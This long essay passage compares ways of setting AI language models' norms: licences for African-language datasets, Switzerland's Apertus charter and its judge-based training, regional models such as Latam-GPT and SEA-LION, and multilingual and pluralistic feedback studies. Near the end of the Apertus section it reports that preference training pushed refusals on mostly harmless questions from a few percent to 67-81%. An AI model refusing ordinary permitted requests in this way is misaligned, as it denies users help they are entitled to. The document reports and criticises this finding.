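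That project also described JW300 as free for non-commercial use. Agić and Vulić had given the licence as "CC-BY-NC-SA-ish", roughly a Creative Commons licence for non-commercial sharing. Masakhane eventually asked lawyers at Strathmore University in Nairobi. In a 2025 talk, *Licensing African Datasets to ensure support for Research and AI*, Omino recalls that the website's copyright notice prohibited text and data mining. When Masakhane's members asked how an American company could own the copyright in African-language text, Omino told them "that's how the law works".

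The owners then refused a formal request for permission, according to *Masakhane*, a case study of the affair that dates the legal audit to 2023. Masakhane dropped the corpus, which halted translation projects and prevented members from sharing models trained on it.

Masakhane and others responded by collecting more of their own data, but new collections that reuse older text can inherit its terms of use. *The ÌròyìnSpeech Text Corpus* (2026) describes 24,905 Yorùbá sentences, about 11,000 of which came from two earlier datasets, according to the project's records. Editors had changed these sentences so much that the team could match fewer than 1,000 to their sources. The terms of both datasets banned commercial use, so the team applied the ban to the whole corpus. The team had also selected for the standard Yorùbá used in broadcasting, which left out regional varieties.

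van Gassen (2026), in *Open but Incompatible*, audited more than 20 families of African datasets and found several such traps. For example, nobody may combine data under Creative Commons' share-alike and non-commercial licences in one published dataset. Tanzil, a source of Quran translations, has a label that permits reuse but also a clause against derivative works, which rules out even annotation.

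### When large companies take open data

Te Hiku's objection to openness, that large companies gain the most from it, applies to Masakhane's datasets too. Omino fears that this reduces African developers to "data collectors" while companies elsewhere sell the finished tools to African governments. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) illustrates the problem with a story based on conversations with African researchers. Four friends and their collaborators build a labelled dataset in 20 languages, and their funder has it released with no restrictions. A global company uses it to make a translation tool that local schools can't afford. The story shows how the harm could happen but isn't evidence of how common it is.

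Some builders have withheld data because of this risk. Wilhelmina Nekoto, listed first on the 2020 paper, later worked on a set of over 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team could not release it because no African-centred licence existed that would benefit the dataset's creators. A simple ban on commercial use wouldn't have helped much, since it would also have stopped local start-ups from using the data.

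Okorie and Omino designed the Nwulite Obodo licence, whose Igbo name means "building the community", to treat users differently depending on where they are. Users in developing countries get permissive terms but must share anything they make from the data under the same licence. Users in high-income countries must also provide a benefit the data's owners ask for, such as money, computing power or a role in the work.

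The designers' accounts of the licence don't quite match. In the 2025 talk, Omino said that African developers would get data under CC0, which sets no conditions on use. Okorie and Omino write in their paper that the licence bars users in developing countries from selling products there that are based on the data. CIPIT, Omino's research centre, adds in its summary that these users must keep the data within developing nations. If the paper is right, a start-up in Nairobi could not sell its tool to Kenyans, which seems to defeat the licence's purpose. Tarkowski (2026), in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*, reads the legal text as containing no general restriction on commercial use.

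Tarkowski also points out that Chinese companies escape the extra duties, because the licence treats a country as developing unless the World Bank classes it as high-income. By April 2026 only one dataset used the licence, a speech collection in Dholuo, which about five million people speak in Kenya. The dataset's makers chose the licence themselves in workshops.

The Esethu licence, from the African research company Lelapa AI, allows free use for research and by African companies, but companies from outside Africa have to pay for commercial use. A Brazilian or Chinese firm would therefore owe a fee under Esethu, though it would owe no benefit under Nwulite Obodo. The fees must fund more data in the same language, which gives speakers paid work.

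Rajab and colleagues applied the licence to recordings in isiXhosa, a South African language, and projected that reinvestment could expand a dataset from 10 hours to 893 in a year. The projection looks far too optimistic. They assume a monthly income that starts at 1% of the cost of making the dataset and rises by 20% each quarter. At the original cost per hour, this income would pay for fewer than two extra hours in the year.

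Both licences would be hard to enforce. Tarkowski questions what a community could do if a company broke the terms. Copyright law may even favour the company. The JW300 case study argues that European exceptions for text mining or American fair use might have protected Masakhane's research, but most African countries have no clear equivalent. An American company could presumably claim fair use if it trained a model on African data without permission.

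Some advocates of openness object that such licences restrict a shared resource. Okorie and Omino reply, much as Te Hiku does, that giving everyone the same terms is unfair to users with fewer means. This is a good answer about who should profit. However, these licences, like Te Hiku's, do little to determine which norms the data contains, and every new licence makes it harder to combine datasets legally.

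### Who pays, and who has time to volunteer

Funders can restrict speakers' choices before a project starts. Omino reports that many grant agreements require release under CC0, so the people who contribute their voices have no say in the licence. Members of the 2020 project chose their own languages, which is a fair reply to the charge that Google set the agenda, but Google Cloud's grant was for building models for languages that already had larger datasets. Critics of current licensing also depend on large donors. Mozilla and Meta funded the law lab behind Okorie and Omino's paper, and Mozilla commissioned Tarkowski's report.

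The volunteers also differ from other speakers. Masakhane didn't ask for a degree, but it recruited through a machine learning school, universities, meetups and Twitter, and worked through Slack, GitHub and video calls. A farmer who speaks only Dendi was unlikely to join. Educated speakers in cities may prefer the broadcast standard, which is also preferred in the Yorùbá corpus, or be unaware that a word is an insult elsewhere. Carnegie Endowment (2024) studied Masakhane and two similar projects, and describes the communities involved as having distinct and often conflicting interests. Paying people doesn't remove the problem. For example, eight people recorded the isiXhosa dataset, although the language has 13 dialects.

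Masakhane has tried to reach more people. The Playbook recommends spoken instructions for people who read little, printed cards, tools that work offline, and flexible hours for people with caring responsibilities. These measures make it easier to label or record, but someone else has usually designed the task, so the work is closer to crowdsourcing than to the fuller participation that Nekoto and colleagues wanted. Where the licence allows it, speakers who dislike a dataset's labels can also relabel it and publish their own version, but the people the first project missed are the least likely to have the time, computer and technical skill to do so.

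## The case for a publicly funded model with a written charter

Some people want a public institution to build the model, partly because volunteer projects mostly hear from people who have time to join them, while a public institution can seek out everyone else. The institution would write the model's norms in a charter, ask residents whether they agree, and train the model on the text. Someone who disliked an answer could then look up the principle behind it and argue for a different principle.

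The main example is Apertus, a Swiss language model. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. The Swiss Confederation funded it, according to *Apertus* (2025), an announcement from USI, a Swiss university.

### Why Switzerland built its own model

Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the project, argues in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (2026) that a country relying on foreign AI lets foreign operators see every question its people send and lets foreign developers decide the model's values and what it refuses to do. Running a foreign model on Swiss computers would solve the first problem but not the second.

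Switzerland had just opened Alps, a public supercomputer with about 11,000 graphics processors, and researchers also wanted to find out whether it could train a large model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, describes this as the trigger for the project, alongside the wish to control the technology and to treat the owners of training data better than large companies do. *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026) presents Apertus as an alternative to corporate AI and as part of a wider movement for public AI, whose supporters include the Mozilla Foundation and the Brookings Institution.

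The argument for a written charter is partly separate from the argument for public money, because a company can write a charter too. Anthropic did so before the Swiss team behind Apertus. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares training on written principles with training on the choices of paid raters, and finds the principles much easier for the public to understand and debate, since nobody else knows why a rater prefers one answer to another. Supporters of public models would add that a public body has less reason to favour its own commercial interests, and that Apertus publishes its data, code and training methods as well as its principles, so outsiders can check how the team applied those principles.

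### The eleven articles

The project's own researchers wrote the Swiss AI Charter, drawing on Swiss constitutional values that include neutrality, federalism, consensus and respect for several languages. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of version 1.0, dated August 2025. The charter is just over two pages long, with 11 articles divided into 68 numbered clauses.

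Much of the charter could apply to a chatbot in any country. Answers should be "helpful, harmless, and honest", a common formula in the industry. The model should separate facts from opinion, admit uncertainty and never pretend to be human. Article 7 is more recognisably Swiss. It favours consensus over winner-take-all outcomes, local decisions over central ones, and gradual steps over abrupt change. Under clause 3.7, the model should avoid taking sides too soon so that it can act as an intermediary.

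Those are contestable political preferences. A campaigner who thinks gradual reform has failed might reasonably ask why a chatbot should be built to favor "steady, careful steps". With a written charter, the campaigner can at least find the clause behind the preference, which would be much harder if it came from thousands of individual ratings.

### What residents said about it

The team then recruited 163 Swiss residents, some through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and the rest through a laboratory at ETH Zurich. They read each article in full and said how far AI chatbots should follow it, from "always/definitely yes" to "always/definitely not". Hernández-Cano and colleagues then calculated an agreement rate for each article:

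agreement = yes answers / (yes answers + no answers)

The formula leaves out people who answered "neutral" or "unsure". The table gives the published rate next to the share of all answers that were some form of yes.

| Article | Yes, as % of all answers | Published agreement rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Response quality | 93.0 | 99.4 |
| 2. Knowledge and reasoning standards | 96.8 | 99.4 |
| 3. Respectful communication | 91.4 | 95.4 |
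| 4. Preventing harm | 97.8 | 98.9 |
| 5. Resolving value conflicts | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| 6. Professional competence boundaries | 88.1 | 92.6 |
| 7. Collective decision-making | 87.5 | 94.9 |
| 8. Autonomy and personal boundaries | 90.7 | 96.4 |
| 9. Long-term orientation and sustainability | 86.0 | 93.6 |
| 10. Human agency | 91.3 | 96.7 |
| 11. AI identity and limits | 88.5 | 95.8 |

The published average approval rate is 97.3%, and the lowest rate is 92.6%, for the article that stops the model from giving licensed medical, legal or financial advice. The numbers have small discrepancies. The 11 published rates average 96.4%, and some answers are listed at 0.5%, but one person in 163 is 0.6%. The table may cover a slightly different group of people from the text. Approval was very high on any calculation, with about 91% of answers being yes when neutral answers are included.

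Hernández-Cano and colleagues conclude that the charter "captures shared Swiss values". The survey shows that residents accept the principles, but not that the principles are particularly Swiss, because nobody asked people in Brazil or Japan the same questions. When residents ranked the articles by importance, they put verified facts and sound reasoning first by a wide margin. Collective decision-making, the most Swiss of the articles, was in the lowest-ranked group.

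Residents also saw the text only after it was finished, and could only approve or disapprove of each article as a whole. Article 3 has nine clauses, and someone who liked eight had no way to object to the ninth alone. Nor could residents propose a principle the researchers hadn't thought of.

Other projects have given the public a larger role. In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment by Anthropic, members of the public gave input on the principles themselves, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* reports that the resulting model performed as well as or better than one trained on the company's own principles. In a survey for *Beyond Preferences* (2026), 51 people compared two charters, choosing one for themselves and one for governing AI used by the US population. Comparing charters is more demanding than approving one, since a person who likes both still has to decide what to give up.

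### How the charter enters the training

The team first trained Apertus on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the tokens not in English. They then fine-tuned it on about 4.2 million examples of good answers, only 226 of which were questions and answers about the charter. The team meant the charter to have most of its effect in the next stage, preference training.

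The team took most of the questions for that stage from a collection made for OLMo 2, an American open model. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sorted them into uncontroversial questions, which have one correct answer whatever a person's ideology, and controversial ones, whose answers depend on ideological commitments. After adding some from other sources, the team had 380,537 uncontroversial questions and 72,698 controversial ones.

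The sorting was rough, matching 73% of 800 labels from volunteers at the two universities. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only 52% of the questions, so a much better score may not have been possible. But errors matter because the sorting determines which questions the charter affects. Whether it is rude to call a stranger *aboki* could easily be mistaken for a factual question about vocabulary, and then nobody would check the answers against the charter.

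Five models from Meta and Alibaba wrote candidate answers to every question, and Apertus wrote ten of its own. The scoring depended on the type of question.

For uncontroversial questions, the Swiss team used Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that other developers had built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained on 26 million preference pairs. The team considered it acceptable to use preferences it hadn't collected because people seldom disagree about correctness and helpfulness.

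For controversial questions, Qwen3-32B acted as a model judge, which means a language model told to grade answers against written principles. It received the whole charter, the question and one answer, along with an instruction to rate the answer from 1 to 9. The team didn't simply take the number the judge was most likely to write. It used the judge's probability for each number to calculate a weighted average:

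R = Σ s × p(s)

Here *s* is a score from 1 to 9 and *p(s)* is the judge's probability of giving it. If the judge gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the score is 0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1. The judge then compared the five best answers in pairs to rank them more precisely.

A raw score of 7.1 is hard to interpret, because some questions get higher scores than others whatever the answer. The training method, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization, therefore converts it into a rank among the ten answers that Apertus had written to the same question:

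R_q = (number of the ten reference answers that score no higher) / 10

If eight of the ten score 7.1 or less, the quantile reward is 0.8.

Training then adjusts how likely the model is to write each answer. It aims for this ratio:

new probability / old probability = exp(R_q / β) / Z, where Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

β limits how far the model may move from its earlier behaviour, and a smaller β allows larger changes. The team's β, adjusted for answer length, averaged about 0.03. At that value, an answer with a quantile reward of 1 should become about 33 times as likely, and one with 0.9 only slightly more likely. The answer in the example, with 0.8, should fall to about 4% of its old probability. In effect, the method makes the top tenth of the answers the model could already write more likely and the rest less likely.

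This makes the charter a relative standard. If all ten of the model's answers to a question are poor, one that is slightly better than the rest still earns the full reward, while a very good answer can earn nothing if all ten are excellent.

The charter can also influence the finished chatbot through its instructions. The team recommends that anyone who runs Apertus as a chatbot give it standing instructions that include a summary of the charter's articles, though operators can leave the summary out.

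### From principles to particular answers

In March 2021, 51.2% of Swiss voters approved a ban on covering the face in public. If a user asks Apertus whether the ban is fair, the model should follow clause 3.8 and distinguish between defending fundamental rights and taking contested partisan positions. Someone who sees the ban as an attack on religious freedom would treat the question as one of fundamental rights, while someone who voted for it would probably treat it as a partisan one. Both could have approved of Article 3 in the survey, so almost unanimous support for a country's principles could still leave its voters evenly divided over what those principles imply.

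Under Article 5 of the charter, a model facing such a conflict should admit that values are in tension, avoid established harms before pursuing uncertain benefits, choose the least invasive option and explain its reasons. This is sensible advice, and 97.5% of residents who took a side approved of it. But it describes how to write an answer about the ban without settling which consideration should weigh more. Residents also ranked the article among the least important, although it probably has the most influence on how the others apply.

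In practice, then, the judge settled these questions many thousands of times. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested whether it could do so reliably. They had Qwen3-32B, the same model that served as the judge, make a good answer worse in successive steps, then checked whether the scores fell in the right order. The test shows that the judge can detect declining quality, which is useful, but it provides little evidence about whether the judge would interpret clause 3.8 as a resident of Zurich or Lugano would.

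The team could test this more directly, with little effort, by showing residents two answers to the question about face coverings, asking which fits the charter better, and comparing their choices with the judge's. This would also show whether residents disagree among themselves.

The judge also gave no reasons. The researchers numbered the clauses so that the judge could tie its assessments to the text, but the scoring instruction was to answer only with the number, without thinking or explaining. A reader can look up the charter and the score but can't find out which clause took two points off an answer. This weakens the claim that written principles are easier to debate than raters' clicks. The Swiss approach still has one advantage here, because the instruction and the judge are both public, so a sceptic can rerun the scoring with another judge and see what changes.

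The judge's Chinese origin matters more for some questions than for others. Alibaba's model probably applies "be courteous" much as a Swiss model would, but there is more reason to worry about "principled neutrality" in an answer about Taiwan, because borrowed components can pass on their makers' habits. Schlag is open about the arrangement, and his 2026 slides state that the team trains the behaviour of Apertus "without direct human feedback". So Swiss residents approved the principles, but no resident's judgement of an actual answer went into the training.

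### A weaker role for the charter in the second version

The team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026 and changed how it used the charter. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate final training stage based on the charter. The model answers a question, and a newer judge from Alibaba, Qwen3.6-27B, reads the answer alongside the charter and writes advice on improving the answer. The developers then calculate how likely the model would have been to write each part of its answer if it had seen the advice, and train it towards those probabilities without the advice. Because the judge now writes comments, people can in principle check how it interprets the charter.

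The team also tried letting the model criticise its own answers. This fitted the charter better, with a win rate of 73.2% against 67.4% for the Alibaba judge, but reduced mathematical ability by roughly 3%. The team chose the Alibaba judge. That may well be the right choice for a model that has to be useful, but the residents had no part in deciding how much weight to give the charter.

The charter stage took two hours and used 8,354 questions, all about safety. The team released only the smaller of the two models with it, because in early tests the larger one got worse at mathematics. They later traced the problem to an inconsistent setting in the software that splits text into tokens. Once this was fixed, the stage improved the larger model's charter alignment by 2.4%. Public AI, the non-profit that offers Apertus to international users, runs the larger model in its main chat service. Its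 announcement, *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), says version 1.5 adheres more strongly to the charter.

That announcement may still be right. Before the charter stage, the team trained the smaller model on answers that a judge had rated for helpfulness alone, and its score on the team's measure of charter alignment rose 22.5 points. Perhaps the charter mostly describes what any helpful chatbot does, or perhaps the measure can't distinguish charter alignment from general helpfulness. Either way, it's hard to see much influence from Article 7 in the result.

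Preference training also made the models refuse far more. On a set of questions that sound dangerous but are mostly harmless, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% after fine-tuning to 81.5% after the later stages, and the larger model's rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Xu and colleagues point out that some of these questions deserve a refusal, so the trend is more informative than the level. The model must refuse harmful requests under Article 4 and should avoid paternalism under Article 8. Residents approved both articles by wide margins, but the training heavily favoured refusal, and nobody asked residents whether they wanted that balance.

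### What came of the plan for wider participation

The researchers planned to open version 1.0 of the charter to a "democratized process" in which other institutions, communities and stakeholders would help refine it. Its preamble also promises participatory refinement.

More than a year later, there is little sign that this has happened. The text has a new name, the Apertus Charter, but Xu and colleagues still cite the 2025 report as its source. EPFL's official announcement, *Apertus 1.5*, mentions feedback from the first release, but in connection with new abilities such as understanding images. The project held a summit for developers of open models in September 2026, according to its website, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*. Researchers wrote the charter and residents approved it, so Schlag's slides from May are accurate in describing it as "our current view on how AI models ought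 to behave".

The Apertus team added one new source of public input in September 2026, when it announced a partnership with Proton, the Swiss company behind the AI assistant Lumo. Users can volunteer feedback, which the researchers will use to improve Apertus, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). This could reveal bad answers that a survey would miss. But Proton's customers have chosen a product known for privacy and may not resemble other residents, and they will be rating answers, not deciding what the charter should contain.

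A proper consultation would be slow, and the team may have judged that better reasoning and image recognition were more urgent. But Switzerland is an unusually good place to try one, because its citizens vote on national questions several times a year.

### How far a public charter reaches

A charter has little influence if people mostly use other models. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus had passed four million downloads by September 2026. The canton of Ticino has decided to use it to translate administrative documents. One Swiss firm that works with it estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tested it to answer residents' questions about the city but hasn't yet used it for clients. The project's leaders reply that they never meant to compete with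 ChatGPT and wanted to provide a foundation for others.

Local control didn't automatically bring local knowledge or remove familiar prejudices either. On the team's own test of facts about Swiss regions, the larger version of the original base model scored 60.2%, while a model of similar size from Alibaba scored 72.7%. *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025) found that Apertus reproduced biases already present in large commercial systems. The larger model's score on a standard English test of social bias has since improved from 68.6% to 80.5%.

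Anyone may adapt Apertus, including its norms, because its licence allows modification and commercial use. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that further training can remove its refusals. Te Hiku would regard this as giving up control, while Masakhane's members might see it as the purpose of an open licence. Romansh speakers who disliked the charter could write their own and retrain the model, if they had the money and skill.

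### Latam-GPT, SEA-LION and the problem of the region

A state isn't a single community. Switzerland has four national languages, and Romansh is the main language of only about 0.5% of its people. A random sample of 163 residents would include, on average, fewer than one such speaker. The team included 46,170 Romansh examples in its fine-tuning data, a real effort for a language that companies mostly ignore, but those examples bear on whether the model can write Romansh rather than on which norms it follows. The survey of norms treated residents as one public, so a high national average could hide a small group that disagreed. This objection is stronger for models that cover a whole region.

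Latam-GPT, launched in February 2026, is meant to serve Latin America. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence coordinates the project with institutions in other countries. The Swiss trained their model from scratch, but the Latam-GPT team started from Meta's Llama 3.1. This saved a great deal of money, which matters in a region with no supercomputer comparable to Switzerland's Alps. The team also began with Spanish and Portuguese and left Indigenous languages for later.

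That order is easy to defend on practical grounds, because far more text exists in Spanish and Portuguese and most people in the region speak one of them. But for speakers of Quechua or Mapudungun, Spanish and Portuguese are the colonial languages. "Latin American" norms drawn from newspapers, court records and school materials in Spanish will mostly be those of people who write in Spanish. If Indigenous languages are added later, their speakers will be contributing to a model after other people have made the main decisions about it. A Mapuche organisation might reasonably prefer a small model of its own, or Te Hiku's kind of guardianship, to joining late.

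SEA-LION, short for "Southeast Asian Languages in One Network", raises a different problem of representation because most speakers of the languages it covers live outside Singapore, whose government funds it. AI Singapore, a government-funded national programme, released the first version in 2023. It trained the early models from scratch and later adapted models from companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba. SEA-LION covers languages including Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and Burmese, and AI Singapore has added a guard model, SEA-Guard, for the region's safety norms. Speakers elsewhere in the region can advise the project or contribute data, but they can't vote out the government that pays for it.

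Supporters would reply that a Burmese speaker's realistic alternative is a model from California or Hangzhou, whose makers are even less accountable to Burmese speakers. Singapore at least has reason to stay on good terms with its neighbours, and many people from the region live there. This is a good argument for building SEA-LION but a weaker one for letting AI Singapore define the region's norms.

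AI Singapore has also made a version of SEA-LION from Apertus. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that the team chose Apertus because it is one of the few truly open models, and researchers need to know exactly what data went into a model and how it was trained. If the team started from the finished chatbot rather than the base model, its version also inherited whatever Apertus had learned from the charter about consensus, neutrality and gradual change. The 163 people who approved those principles all lived in Switzerland, though some Indonesians and Thais might like them.

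## The case for one shared model trained on feedback from many groups

If AI Singapore's version of Apertus favours consensus and gradual change, Indonesians could fairly complain that they weren't consulted. Supporters of a shared model want to collect feedback from them and from people in many other countries, and train one strong general model on all of it. They think this model would serve most speakers better than a separate small model for each language. Much of the research behind this view comes from Cohere, Meta and Anthropic, which all make general models and so have an interest in the conclusion.

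### Why build one model instead of many

The most obvious reason to share a model is that adding a group's feedback to one that already works well costs far less than training a new one. The University of Waikato's researchers couldn't afford to train a Māori model from scratch. Switzerland had the money to train Apertus, but the model still trailed the best ones at launch.

Training a model to follow stated norms also takes skill. When a team from Anthropic trained two small models on written principles in 2023, early versions answered "hey" by apologising for their previous harmful responses. The team wrote in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) that it might not have succeeded without working closely with the method's original developers. The skill is probably less rare now, since the Swiss team has trained Apertus on its own charter, but a WhatsApp group like the one behind the Hula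 project would still struggle.

A general model can also use what it learned in one language to answer in another. A model trained only on the Hula project's sentence pairs could answer almost no questions about medicine or tax.

Many speakers also move between cultures. A Hausa trader who moves from Kano to Lagos may call friends *aboki* at home and hear the word as an insult at work. A model built by and for northerners would suit only part of the trader's life, whereas a shared model could in principle explain both uses. With many small models, users also have to decide which community they belong to, even if they belong to several.

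Finally, general models have most of the influence. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* argues that public input is crucial if generative AI is going to shape how people work and communicate on a mass scale. On this view, a community that perfects its own small model still needs a say in the large ones, because most of its members will use those.

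### How Cohere separated global from local harm

Cohere's research lab made an early attempt to train one model on several populations' ideas of harm. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino to write prompts that might draw a harmful answer from a chatbot. The speakers wrote 7,419 prompts, roughly 900 in each language. For each prompt, they named the dialect, translated the text into English without Google Translate, and chose a category such as hate speech or self-harm. They also labelled the harm "global" if people everywhere would recognise it, or "local" if it depended on a particular culture or history.

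In the guidelines' examples, a question about how to build a bomb is global, while a question about the best way to consume marijuana is local, because many countries allow it. A mother's question about keeping her "little monkey" healthy is also local, because "monkey" is a fond word for a baby in some languages but very offensive in Persian. A prompt that depended on the two meanings of *aboki* would presumably be local too.

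The local label covers both differences in norms and gaps in knowledge. People disagree about marijuana even when they know the facts. But one Filipino prompt was about why the Badjao should not be educated, and almost anyone would find it harmful once they learned that the Badjao are an Indigenous group whom the education system has left out. A shared model can handle the Badjao prompt by learning more about the Philippines. For the marijuana prompt, more data won't settle whose rule applies, so someone has to decide.

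Individual writers had a lot of discretion. One French prompt labeled local asked for ideas to expose the incompetence of the police and get their funding cut, which many French voters would consider ordinary politics. The share of local prompts ranged from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino, probably because writers applied the label differently rather than because Arabic speakers have so few local sensitivities. The guidelines warned that many submissions had chosen the wrong label.

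The training experiments covered only six of the eight languages because the team's base model, Aya 23, did not support Serbian or Filipino. The experiments therefore left out the language with the largest share of local prompts.

To get enough training data, the researchers took 50 global and 50 local prompts per language and had a Cohere model write variations on them. Two Cohere models answered each prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4 chose the better answer. The standard for a good answer therefore came from an American company's model, even though native speakers had decided what to ask. The team mixed the resulting 5,457 safety examples with 30,000 general ones derived from an English dataset.

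They compared two training methods. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to write the answers that GPT-4 preferred. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, also uses the rejected answers and doesn't need a separate reward model. It adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

*x* is the prompt, *y₊* the preferred answer and *y₋* the rejected one. π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability it assigned to that answer before training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how much a given change counts. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

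DPO worked best on a model that had already been fine-tuned. On English prompts translated into the other five languages, this combination reduced harmful answers by 54.7%. On ordinary questions, GPT-4 preferred its answers over the base model's in 71% of comparisons. Fine-tuning alone reduced harm slightly more, by 56.6%, but its win rate was only 67.4%. DPO alone did worse on both measures, with a win rate of 48%.

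On the native speakers' prompts, the combination reduced harm in every language, by between 32.1% in French and 79.0% in Arabic. This gives some support to a shared model, because no language had to get worse for another to improve. But local harm in French rose, and the researchers could not explain why.

They then trained on global prompts alone and local prompts alone, to see whether training on one kind helped with the other. The table shows how much fine-tuning followed by DPO reduced harmful answers.

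| Safety prompts used in training | Fall in local harm (%) | Fall in global harm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 59.3 | 66.2 |
| Local only | 71.1 | 77.8 |
| Both | 59.7 | 64.3 |

Local prompts alone worked best against both kinds of harm. This is probably the study's best evidence for a shared model, since examples from particular cultures made the model safer in general. Strangely, adding global prompts made even global harm worse, so a replication would be useful.

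GPT-4 also judged which answers were harmful, but it rated only about half as many harmful as native speakers did when they checked a sample from the model with both kinds of training (14.4% versus 30.5%). The training did help, since the speakers had rated 56.7% of the base model's answers harmful.

### Why models' answers resemble one another

Even if native speakers had chosen the answers themselves, they could only have picked from what two Cohere models had written. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) compare this to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. The team, mostly at Meta, wanted to know how often chatbots leave out the answer a person would have liked best.

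Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. They had selected three of the answers to differ in values, and the fourth was a Meta model's default answer. Someone struggling with a loss, for example, might want an answer that draws on their faith or one that doesn't mention religion.

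Most of the requests tested one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from valuing economic and physical security to valuing self-expression. The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged the scores for each person. They then scored 21 language models on the same requests.

In all five countries, people's scores spread widely across both dimensions. In English, the models' scores fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner, which covered only 41% of people's scores. The models are older than today's, so the figure may have changed. They leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, but some gave more traditional answers in Hindi. That might suit a traditional Hindi speaker, but a secular one would get answers based on the language they typed in.

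The variation in values within each country supports the argument about people between cultures. An "Italian" or "Indian" model with one set of values would fail many Italians or Indians. This variation is also a problem for a shared model, because developers usually collect preferences by asking people to choose among several answers drawn independently from one model, and these answers tend to express the same values. If all the answers are secular, developers can't learn anything about a religious person's views on religion from the one they choose.

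Zhang and colleagues' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, which makes a candidate answer less likely if the set already has a similar one. They implemented it by asking a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one that emphasised security rose from 30% to 53%.

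The researchers then tested whether models could learn from these varied answers. They took prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset unrelated to Cohere's project despite the name, and used four training and prompting methods to steer two Meta models towards each end of the two dimensions. Models fine-tuned on ordinary answers, even from 21 different models, beat the originals little more often than chance. Those fine-tuned on varied answers from just one model won about 70–90% of the time.

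A version of GPT-4 both chose the preferred answers in training and judged the results. The test therefore shows that models can learn these values from varied answers, but not that religious Brazilians would like what the models write.

Meta used the method to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid people in the same five countries. About 66% of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, and the rest are in English. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagreed. For 44% of the comparisons, people also explained their choice.

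All five languages are widely spoken. The dataset has nothing in Hausa, Māori or Central Kurdish, and an Indian who reads neither Hindi nor English could not have taken part. The sampling method, which asks a model for four different answers, may also be hard to extend to such languages. Zhang and colleagues think models already contain information about diverse values but don't express it by default. That is plausible for the values of Italian Catholics, but a model may have no information about how Hula speakers comfort the bereaved, in which case its four answers would be guesses.

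### Input without control

Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, object that projects like these let people give input but not control the result. People give input when they rate answers or propose principles, but they have some control if they can change the model, stop its release or withdraw their contribution. Te Hiku's language specialists had control when they held back the model that wrote *haka mua*, but none of the 3,603 people who worked on Community Alignment could hold back a Meta model.

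Peter and Devlin reviewed several projects, including Cohere's, Anthropic's and an early account of Meta's, and found that all of them consulted people but gave them no power to influence the final model. They worry that consultation can even strengthen a company's position by making its decisions look more legitimate. They also note that paid annotators tend to put what they think the client wants ahead of their own views, so hiring a more diverse group of annotators may add less diversity than it seems.

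Peter and Devlin propose instead that communities own the part of a model that represents them. Low-rank adaptation stores the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version in a small file. Peter and Devlin imagine communities training such files to voice video game characters, licensing them to studios, and withdrawing the licence if they dislike a storyline. They accept that some communities lack the money, time or expertise for this.

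This proposal still relies on a shared base model, so the disagreement is mostly about who owns the final layer. It also doesn't solve the problem of representing people who belong to several groups. Peter and Devlin doubt that combining a file for "elderly" with one for "working class" would represent elderly working-class people, and say those people should take part themselves. The Hausa trader in Lagos would presumably need a third file too. Peter and Devlin also don't want decentralisation everywhere. They would accept central oversight of a chatbot that informs voters, because a separate model for each political party could create echo chambers.

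### One principle from the public

Anthropic's experiment is a good test of their objection, because the public wrote the principles and the company later published its own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants had to be somewhat familiar with generative AI, because people who weren't had submitted confused statements in a trial run.

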